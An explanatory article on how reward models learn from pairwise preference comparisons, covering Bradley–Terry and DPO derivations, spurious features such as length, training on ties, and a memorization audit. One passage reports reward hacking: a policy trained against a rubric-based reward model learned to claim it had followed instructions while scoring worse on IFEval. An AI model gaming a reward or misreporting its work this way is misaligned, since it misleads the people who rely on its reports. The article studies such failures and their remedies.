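# Reward models trained without correct answers: what they learn and where they fail to generalize

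## Learning a score from comparisons when nobody has the right answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, meant to track how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good. People find it hard to put a number on these qualities, but they can usually say which of two responses they prefer. So developers collect comparisons, each with one prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". They train the reward model to give the chosen response the higher score.

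The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. Next they collect comparisons and train a reward model on them, usually starting from that same language model. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

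RLHF is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others alongside it: automatic checks against a known solution, common in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies one by one. Comparisons matter most where there is no known right answer and no reliable check for grading a response. It is then hard to tell whether the score tracks quality or something merely correlated with being chosen.

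### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

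Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%. In training, the labels are known and the scores are not, so developers adjust the reward model to lower the average of this loss over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and large when it scores far below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

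Suppose someone asks how many moons Mars has. Response A says three, response B says twelve, and a reward model scores them 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, so the prediction and the loss don't change. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero is on the scale, and a score of 102 is no evidence that an answer is good. Mars has two moons, so both responses are wrong, but the formula and the loss don't depend on whether either response is correct.

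The 73% can be read as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator would pick A. This reading follows from one set of assumptions that leads to the formula, given in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024). Every response has a fixed true value. An annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the larger sum. Across annotators, the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. (A Gaussian distribution gives Thurstone's classical model instead.) If most annotators share a bias, such as a taste for confident prose, the assumption that the difference is centred on zero fails, and the fitted score counts that taste as part of a response's value.

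A reward model has very little data on any one response, which typically appears in only one comparison in the training set. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the responses of anonymous language models. Its data covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average, which is enough to estimate each model's score separately. A reward model instead computes the score from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair applies to all the others. Sun and colleagues prove that such a fit can approach the true preference probabilities under suitable conditions, but the result depends heavily on which features the model uses.

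### Four comparisons and a word counter

Here are four invented comparisons. In each, the annotator chose the more accurate or more complete response, which was also the longer one. The last column gives the prediction of a scorer that only multiplies the number of words by 0.1.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Predicted chance of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | 90 words | 40 words | 99.3% |
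| How do I boil an egg? | 70 words | 40 words | 95.3% |
| What caused the First World War? | 110 words | 50 words | 99.8% |
| Write a birthday message for my aunt. | 45 words | 25 words | 88.1% |

The word counter makes no errors on these four pairs. Its average loss is about 0.05, and multiplying the word count by 1 instead of 0.1 would reduce that to almost zero. A scorer that responded to accuracy and completeness could do equally well, so the four labels can't distinguish the two scorers. They disagree on a fifth pair, which has a correct answer of 30 words and a wrong one of 90. The word counter gives the wrong answer a 99.8% chance of being preferred.

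Length is a spurious feature here because it predicts which response annotators chose without making the response better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the problem to missing information in the label, which records which response won but not which qualities decided the choice or how much each counted. The reward model has to infer these from patterns across similar pairs.

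Real training sets can show this pattern. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that chosen responses were significantly longer than rejected ones, so the team capped the gap at 100 tokens (words or fragments of words). Such a cap weakens the correlation between length and preference, which someone had to think to look for. Correlations with other features, such as tone or formatting, need separate fixes.

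### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model exists, developers usually freeze it and train the policy against it. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a frozen copy of the starting model supplies a measure of how far the policy has drifted. The learning algorithm then tries to maximize

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β sets the price of drifting. Lambert explains the penalty by the nature of the score, which is "at best a proxy objective".

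Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the best policy for the objective above has a known form. For a prompt x and a response y,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

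r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the gap between two scores. The added 100 in the Mars example cancelled for the same reason. The remaining loss contains only the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the starting model, and developers can minimize it directly on the comparisons.

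A language model trained this way is also an implicit reward model. Its score for a response is β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which measures how much training has raised the response's probability. With β at 0.1, a response whose probability has tripled scores 0.11, and one whose probability has halved scores −0.07. An explicit reward model instead adds a small final layer to a language model, which computes a single score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the two differ little, since developers can train both from the same language model, on the same data and with the same loss.

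The difference between implicit and explicit reward models still affects what they learn. An early comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), linked the quality of an implicit reward model to the underlying language model's ability to generate responses. Razin and colleagues tested a version of that idea with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. Their implicit reward models told valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of unseen pairs, slightly ahead of the explicit ones at 98.0%. The underlying language models could not produce a single valid route, so judging routes well in this test did not depend on being able to generate them. Razin and colleagues attributed the usual weakness of implicit reward models to a heavier reliance on the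 exact wording of responses.

### What it means to have no correct reference

"Nobody has the right answer" describes several situations, which call for different kinds of caution. In the most familiar one, people judge responses without an answer key. Lambert prints two short poems about a goldfish by different language models and asks which is better, then contrasts this with asking who the president of the United States is. Only the second question has an answer that could settle a dispute. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, but standard training uses only which response they preferred, so slight and strong preferences count the same.

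In other cases both answers are wrong, or probably wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that models can still learn from pairs in which every response is incorrect. In the Mars example, the label can be accurate because three is closer to two than twelve is, even though neither answer is right. For *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) filtered a public collection of comparisons to keep only responses from models clearly weaker than the ones they meant to train. They hypothesized that the difference in quality within a pair can be enough to improve a model that already surpasses both responses.

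Finally, the label may come from a rule of thumb or a language model, with no person reading the responses. Geng and colleagues also paired responses from a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) with those from a model half that size in the same family, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They acknowledge that the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. *Olmo 3* applies the same rule to models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model picks the better response using written principles. A model can also supply labels for its own training, for instance based on how confident it is in an answer.

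Much of the appeal of using language models to compare responses is their low cost. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one from a language model less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. Bias is the greater concern for a reward model. If larger models tend to write longer responses, a rule that always favours the larger model partly favours length, and collecting more pairs will only reinforce that preference.

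### Grading against a known answer

When a correct reference answer exists, the grader decides whether a response matches it rather than how good the response is. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes reference-free grading as R(q, r), a reward computed from a question and a response, and reference-based grading as R(q, gt, r), which also takes in the reference answer, or "ground truth". In tests, a reference-free reward model passes an item if it scores the better of two responses higher, whereas a reference-based grader has to judge a single response right or wrong.

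Yan and colleagues assembled 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people checked every item. They then asked language models to judge the responses with and without the reference answer. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, judged 95.8% of responses correctly with the reference and 78.9% without it. Without the reference, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 19 percentage points for eleven of the twelve judges. The other judge, a very small model, did worse than chance in both conditions. Six reward models that don't use a reference answer ranked the correct response above the incorrect one in 62.4% to 78.0% of the same pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

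All of these questions have answers, and the benchmark leaves out proofs and open-ended prompts. The figures therefore measure how much worse a grader does when an answer exists but the grader isn't given it. Nobody can compute that figure for a poem about a goldfish, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be similar.

Grading isn't trivial with a reference answer either. On a harder set of 1,000 responses, drawn from cases that had split five strong judges, the best graders reached 87.9%. Simple matching rules are more limited. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a large set of exam questions, and 45.4% of the questions drawn from many subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could match. For the rest, they had a language model compare each response with an expert's written answer. Two quite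 different language models agreed closely on these verdicts, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.86. Both models could still be wrong when they agree, but their agreement would be harder to interpret without a reference.

### Where a score can go wrong

A reward model learns from the responses in its comparisons. Its training range is the span of quality and style that those responses cover. For the word counter above, the training range for length is 25 to 110 words.

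A score can put responses in the wrong order within that range, as it did with the fifth pair, where both lengths, 30 and 90 words, were familiar. The usual test is accuracy on unseen comparisons, which measures how often the chosen response gets the higher score. When those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, they may share its coincidences. For example, if the chosen response is always the longer one there too, the word counter has 100% accuracy.

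A score can also be reliable within the range of the training comparisons and fail outside it. Longer egg-boiling advice may be better between 40 and 70 words, but the word counter gives a 3,000-word guide a score of 300, against 7 for the good answer in the table. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model on general chat comparisons, then tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar material. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. A model that is robust to one kind of change may therefore not be robust to another. Responses better than any in the training comparisons are another kind of unfamiliar material, and a policy that improves will eventually produce them.

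The remaining failure appears only when someone trains a policy to maximize the score. An audit checks a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training generates new ones, and each update shifts them towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. A flaw that affects one response in a thousand barely shows in an audit, yet training can reinforce it until nearly every response exploits it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports an example from reward models that judge responses against rubrics. Among those that compare responses in pairs, the one most accurate on preference data produced a policy that began to claim it had followed instructions. That policy did worse than the model it had started from on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

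## What can be proved about a score fitted to comparisons

Researchers can study some of these failures with proofs instead of experiments. A proof shows what a reward model would learn if the annotators, the pairs and the model met certain conditions. How well the result applies to real training depends on how closely training meets those conditions.

### Agreement with labels and the true order

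For some purposes, a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. A developer who generates sixteen responses and keeps the highest-scoring one would keep the same one if every score doubled. Sun and colleagues use the term "order consistency" to mean that, for any two responses, the one with the higher true reward also gets the higher learned score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward has this property.

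When a policy trains against the score, the result depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. In the objective with the KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient β, so the policy moves further from the reference policy even though the ranking is the same.

Nobody observes the true reward, so developers can only check the order against labels. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger. They prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the labels must also agree with the true order. Suppose the model matches at least 1 − δε of the labels, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 0.15. Suppose also that, on all but a fraction κ of pairs, annotators pick the better response with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε. Then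 the model orders at least this share of pairs correctly:

1 − 4ε − κ − δ

These conditions are demanding. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the model has to match 99.75% of the labels, and annotators have to be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly every pair. The guaranteed accuracy is 75% minus κ. Even with the most favourable choice of ε and δ, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds 50% only if the model matches more than 98.4% of the labels.

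Real annotators are unlikely to get near that. In an example by Sun and colleagues, the true rewards of responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution, and annotators make more mistakes on pairs with similar rewards. Across the four combinations of annotator skill and response diversity they work out, 67% to 84% of the labels are correct. On new pairs labeled the same way, even a perfect reward model would match at most 84% of the labels, because it would disagree with every wrong one.

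A reward model can rank responses well even when it matches only a modest share of the annotators' labels. Suppose annotators label 75% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent of the model's. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly will then match only 70% of the labels (0.9 × 0.75 where both are right, plus 0.1 × 0.25 where both are wrong). The calculation fails if annotators and model share a mistake, such as favouring longer responses. Sun and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the chance of a label error depends only on the gap in true reward between the two responses.

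### What the score converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons and don't assume that a true reward exists. For any two responses to a prompt, the data imply a preference probability, which is the share of their comparisons that the first response wins. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, up to constants that don't depend on the score, the Bradley–Terry loss is

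the average over comparisons of KL(observed probability ‖ predicted probability)

With unlimited data, training finds the score whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones. This projects the observed probabilities onto the Bradley–Terry family, the set of probabilities that some score can produce. If the observed probabilities belong to that family, training recovers them. Otherwise, it finds a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that appear more often.

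The compromise can reverse the majority's order. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but no set of scores produces these three probabilities. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives B a score of 1.16, A 0.80 and C 0. B comes first because annotators prefer it to C so often, and the fit predicts that they will prefer A to B only 41% of the time. If A and B are compared ten times as often as the other pairs, A comes first again, even though the preferences are the same. If preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can match all three.

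Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data. They built two sets of preference probabilities with the same projection, but a score could reproduce only one set exactly. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where an exact fit was possible, and from 10.2 to 6.6 where it wasn't.

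The score has a simple formula if the winner comes from one distribution, p₊, and the loser comes independently from another, p₋. The odds that y beat y′, and not the reverse, are then p₊(y | x) p₋(y′ | x) to p₊(y′ | x) p₋(y | x). Taking the logarithm gives a gap between two scores of the form

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

This score measures how much more typical a response is of chosen responses than of rejected ones. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler way to get the same score. They train an ordinary classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, one response at a time, and use its log-odds as the score.

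The pairs that Geng and colleagues labelled by model size fit this description well, since the two models wrote independently of each other. A score fitted to such pairs measures how typical a response is of the larger model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the larger model answers correctly 60% of the time and the smaller one 50%. The larger model also uses some stock phrase in 2% of its responses and the smaller one in 0.5%, regardless of whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then scores 0.41 more than an incorrect one, while the phrase adds 1.40 because it is stronger evidence of which model wrote the response.

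In ordinary annotation, the chosen and rejected responses are not independent, because an annotator sees both and picks one. A Bradley–Terry score can still fit the preferences exactly, but it need not equal the ratio above. Pukdee and colleagues single out pairs in which someone edited the rejected response to produce the chosen one, and they regard such strong dependence as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data.

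If some kind of response never appears among the winners or the losers, both probabilities in the formula are zero and their ratio is undefined. The recovery result covers only comparisons that can occur in the data. For other responses, including any better than those in the training set, the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Margin and connectivity

Real training sets are finite, so the learned scores contain errors. Pukdee and colleagues show that two properties of the data determine how much these errors matter. The first is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two responses. If the error in the learned gap is smaller than the true gap, the learned scores still rank the two responses correctly.

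The second is connectivity, which is how well the training comparisons constrain the scores of the test responses. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D leaves the gap within each pair unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine whether A is better than C. Reward models partly avoid this problem because they compute scores from features that all responses share, but the comparisons may not show which features matter. For example, a scorer based on accuracy could produce the same gaps as the word counter on the four invented comparisons in the first section and still disagree with it on the fifth pair.

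Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity by considering every pair of scorers, f and g, that the model could represent. For each pair they compute

(average squared difference between the gaps that f and g give the training comparisons) / (variance of f − g over the test responses)

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio. It is zero if two scorers can give the same score gap on every training pair and still rank the test responses differently. For a score that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the training pairs vary in the direction where they vary least.

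The resulting bound on accuracy holds for any threshold k:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

Here complexity measures how flexible the model is relative to the amount of data, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In synthetic tests with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they chose the losing response. Very easy and very hard losing responses both led to low connectivity, which reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

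They also computed both quantities for four public preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs by fitting a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four reward models on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
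| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beats the first two datasets despite smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, whereas the test pairs cover general instructions. There are only four datasets, and one is an exception to the pattern, since PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but slightly outperforms HH-RLHF. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the last column measures agreement with that model.

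Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, comparing responses to different prompts raises the share of correct labels, because the gaps in quality are larger on average. By their analysis, however, pairs with fairly similar rewards are better for estimating the size of a reward gap. A win rate of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 and one of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9, and telling those two rates apart takes a great many comparisons.

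### How a spurious feature gets weight

Low connectivity leaves the weight on a feature undetermined. Training can also give a spurious feature a definite weight that remains however much data is added. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for that weight when the score is a weighted sum of features.

Write Δ for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and θ for the weights. The gap between the two scores is θ·Δ, and the loss is the average of −log σ(βθ·Δ). In DPO, θ stands for the change from the starting model and β is the price of drifting. An explicit reward model corresponds to β = 1. The gradient of the loss is

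−β × average of [1 − σ(βθ·Δ)] Δ

When the gaps are small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4. (The error stays below 0.02 for gaps up to 1.) Substituting this gives

gradient ≈ −(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ

where μ is the average of Δ, and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries. Training stops changing the weights when the gradient is zero, which happens when

Σθ = (2/β) μ

Now take just two features, quality and length. Let β = 1, scale both features so that their average squared difference is 1, and call the correlation between them ρ. Solving the two equations gives a length weight of

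θ(length) = 2 [μ(length) − ρ μ(quality)] / (1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues call the first term's contribution mean bias, which arises when chosen responses are longer on average. They call the second term's contribution correlation leakage, because it arises when length differences correlate with quality differences. In this example the two contributions have opposite signs.

Suppose ρ = 0.5 and μ = (0.5, 0.25), so chosen responses lead by 0.5 in quality and by 0.25 in length. The weights are then (1, 0). Length gets no weight because chosen responses are longer only by as much as their higher quality would predict. If raters also like length for its own sake and the average lead in length rises to 0.4, the weights become (0.8, 0.4).

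Leakage can make the score penalize length even without mean bias. If chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average, so that μ = (0.5, 0), the weights are (1.33, −0.67). Better responses tend to be longer in this example, so an equal average length means that raters preferred the shorter of two equally good responses.

The weights (0.8, 0.4) do little harm while quality and length keep their usual relationship. But a response that is one unit better than its rival and three units shorter scores 0.4 lower with these weights, when it would score 1 higher with the weights (1, 0). Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance under new conditions into an estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows, and a shift error, which doesn't. More comparisons from the same source reduce only the estimation error, so they give a more precise estimate of the same wrong weights.

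### Whether it happens with correct labels

Moya and colleagues assume that raters ignore spurious features, and conclude that those features will "generically" get weight anyway. The appendix defines "generically" as for all combinations of μ and Σ except a set of measure zero, in which mean bias and leakage cancel exactly. This exception would be negligible if μ and Σ could vary independently.

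When labels are correct, μ and Σ cannot vary independently. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with true weights θ*, and the gaps are small, then μ is approximately Σθ*/2. Putting this into the equation with β = 1 gives θ = θ*, so a feature that raters ignore gets a weight of zero, as with the weights (1, 0) above. Correct labels therefore produce the exact cancellation that the theorem sets aside as exceptional. This does not depend on small gaps, because the projection result of Pukdee and colleagues implies that training recovers the true weights whenever a score can reproduce the preferences and the comparisons distinguish the features.

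So correlation with quality isn't enough. Something else has to go wrong, and in the main experiments by Moya and colleagues something does.

| Experiment | Who or what the labels follow | Why spurious features get weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | A simulated rater who responds to all the features | The rater likes the spurious features |
| Neural network | True quality, which the causal features show only with noise | The spurious features add information about quality |
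| Hotel recommendations | True quality, with no errors | The spurious features track quality almost perfectly, and training is short |
| Five-item example | A simulated rater who ignores the spurious feature | It changes only when a causal feature does, so the data can't separate them |

The noisy case is probably the most relevant to language models. A reward model can measure length easily, but it has to infer accuracy from the text, and without a correct reference it will often be wrong. In the earlier example with correct labels, suppose the model's measurement of quality contains an error as large as the variation in quality itself. The average squared difference in the quality feature rises from 1 to 2, and everything else stays the same. The weights on quality and length change from (1, 0) to (0.43, 0.29). Even though the labels are unbiased, length gets weight because it helps to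 predict quality, which the model now measures with error.

In the five-item example, the data determine only the sum of two weights, one causal and one spurious. The theorem requires Σ to be invertible, so it does not cover this case, where connectivity is zero.

Stopping training early can also leave weight on spurious features. The first step moves the weights in the direction of μ, so with μ = (0.5, 0.25) length initially gains half as much weight as quality, and later steps have to undo this. Moya and colleagues ran one linear experiment in which the simulated rater responded only to causal features that correlated with the spurious ones. The spurious weight overshot, then drifted down, and was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. They attribute the mismatch to gaps that had grown too large for the approximation. The downward drift would also be consistent with training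 slowly removing weight that the first steps had added.

The theorem therefore applies only when at least one of these departures from ideal conditions is present. The departures are common enough in practice that its warning still matters, but they call for different remedies. Better raters would help with only the first of the four experiments in the table.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the loss unchanged. They add pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, called ties, and choose the winner of each pair at random.

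The logistic loss explains why random labels on ties help. Suppose two responses are equally good, but a reward model scores the longer one 1 point higher. As in the Mars example, its loss is 0.31 if the label favors the longer response and 1.31 if it favors the shorter one, so random labels give an average loss of 0.81. Scoring both responses equally gives a loss of 0.69 under either label, so training reduces the gap between the scores. Because the responses have the same quality, the model can only do this by putting less weight on the features that differ.

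In the equation for the weights, ties add nothing to μ, because their random labels cancel out. They add variation to the spurious part of Σ. If a fraction α of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons, the weights satisfy

[αΣ + (1 − α)Σ(tie)] θ = (2α/β) μ

For the raters who like length, the weights are 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on length. Making 30% of the pairs ties changes these weights to 0.87 and 0.25 if length varies as much in the ties as in the other pairs, and to 0.95 and 0.10 if its variance in the ties is five times as large. The weight on quality rises because the fit no longer attributes some of quality's effect to length. If the length weight is already zero, exact ties change neither weight. With several spurious features, the proof that ties reduce reliance on them requires the extra assumption that ties do not strengthen the pull towards any spurious feature by more than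 they weaken it.

In the neural-network experiment, a network trained on ordinary comparisons alone ordered only about 25% of pairs correctly once the researchers reversed the spurious correlation. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons didn't help. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy rose to about 70%.

In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues used DPO to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and similar details didn't matter, but in the training data their correlation with quality was 0.99. The researchers also trained some models on ties, which made up 30% of those models' training pairs. The "contrasting" ties gave one hotel the best irrelevant details and the other the worst,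 while the "ordinary" ties kept the usual correlation.

| Training | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Contrasting ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In a separate series of runs, making just 10% of the pairs ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 percentage points, about half of the gain from making 50% of them ties. Puzzlingly, with contrasting ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. A smaller weight on the spurious details can't explain that by itself, since any remaining weight should lower accuracy most when the correlation is reversed.

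Training on ties takes extra compute, and some ties are more useful than others. In the follow-up paper *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) work out which ones to keep. They create candidates by altering the spurious features of a preferred response while trying to preserve its substance. They then estimate how much each candidate would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The estimate depends on the gap between the current model's scores for the two versions, and on whether closing that gap would move the model's weights in a useful direction. Keeping the candidates with the largest estimates is the best choice as long as the ties' total weight in training is small.

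The second part of the estimate takes a lot of computation and requires knowing which features are spurious. A rule that takes less computation keeps the ties with the largest gap m, regardless of its sign. If the differences between the two versions follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as the spurious differences in the original data, the expected benefit is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so a tie with a gap of 2 has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 0.2. In tests on linear models, neural networks and language models, both rules achieved the same effect as randomly chosen ties with fewer ties.

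Selecting pairs by the size of the gap between their scores risks favouring failed ties, where the two versions of a response were meant to be equally good but are not. If an edit accidentally removes something useful, a good reward model will correctly give the two versions very different scores.

### Recognizing a tie

In the hotel experiment, the researchers could find ties because they had defined quality themselves. Someone working with real responses has to judge whether two are equally good, which may be no easier than judging which is better. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that equality is hard to verify, and leave open how unequal the responses can be before the method fails.

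Small labeling errors in no particular direction have little effect. Random labels on pairs of nearly equal responses slightly reduce the model's weight on quality. In the two-feature example, the weight falls by about 4% if 30% of the pairs are near-ties whose quality differences have a tenth of the usual variance.

Systematic mistakes are more serious. The raters behind the weights (0.8, 0.4) treat one unit of length as worth half a unit of quality, so they see a tie when one response is one unit longer and half a unit worse than the other. Adding any number of these false ties to their comparisons leaves the weights unchanged, because the model already scores the two responses equally. But if the same ties make up 30% of the pairs in a dataset whose other labels are correct, the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.18.

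The ties therefore have to come from a better source than the original labels. When developers know or suspect which feature is spurious, they can change that feature in a response and keep the content, so nobody has to compare quality. When developers don't have a particular feature in mind, Moya and colleagues suggest pairing responses to different prompts, since such pairs differ in many features at once. A more careful judge can also help, because two responses that the judge finds equal after close checking may still differ in whatever impressed the original raters. Training on those ties would reduce the weight on features that misled only the original raters, but it would not correct errors that the careful judge shares with them.

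## What audits of trained reward models find: length, confidence and model identity

A proof can show when a reward model will learn to give weight to a spurious feature. Researchers audit a trained model to find out which spurious features it did learn to give weight to. They use the model to score responses that they have collected or altered, and look for patterns in the scores.

### What a reward model memorizes

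*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measures how much a reward model's judgment of a pair of responses depends on having trained on that pair. It uses two public datasets. For PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, which gives 57,900 pairs. For Community Alignment, people picked the best of four responses from one model, and the English-language part gives 137,000 pairs.

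For each dataset, they trained the same reward model 25 times and left out about a fifth of the users each time. Every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. The memorization of a pair is

(average probability of the chosen response when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it wasn't)

where the probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a pair averages 95% in the 20 runs and 55% in the other five. Its memorization is 0.40, so the reward model gets it right mostly because it has seen the label. A pair that averages 97% and 93% needed hardly any memorization.

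The researchers deliberately trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after the first. Final accuracy was 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment, two or three points below the peak. Developers would normally stop earlier, so their reward models should memorize less.

Verhoeven and colleagues then described each response by 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' information about the users and the language models. They trained a small neural network to predict how well the reward model would do on each pair of responses, based on the differences between the two.

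| What the network predicts | Variance explained, PRISM | Variance explained, Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on pairs in training | 56% | 63% |
| Performance on unseen pairs | 52% | 38% |
| Memorization | 39% | 33% |

The inputs include how strongly users preferred the chosen response, so these figures don't measure bias directly. Comparing the features that matter for training pairs with those that matter for unseen pairs is more informative.

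The strength of the users' preference was among the best predictors of the reward model's performance on training pairs, but it mattered less than half as much on unseen pairs. The model had closely fitted the clear-cut pairs in training without learning to recognize equally clear-cut pairs elsewhere. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would learn a general rule for the obvious cases and memorize the close or controversial ones.

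Part of this result may come from the training method. For PRISM, the loss included the users' margin of preference, and Llama 2's developers had found that such a term helps on easily separable pairs and hurts on similar ones. The pattern also appeared for Community Alignment, whose loss had no such term. But those users gave no ratings, so the researchers estimated the margin from prompts that several people happened to use, and few conversations began with such a prompt.

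The reward models also memorized traces of how each dataset was made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. In Community Alignment, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education. Their English and topics did not differ noticeably from other users', but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models were not given users' education or recruitment dates, so they must have relied on something in the prompts and choices. Each run still included most of this group, so the result could also mean that its members' choices vary more from person to person.

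Length and compliance showed the opposite pattern. Differences in length and complexity affected predictions on unseen pairs about twice as much as on training pairs. The reward models scored longer responses higher by default and memorized the cases where users preferred a shorter one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs typically had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models favored responses that complied and memorized the cases where a user preferred a refusal. A test on the training data would therefore understate how much a reward model relies on length, because the model has memorized the exceptions.

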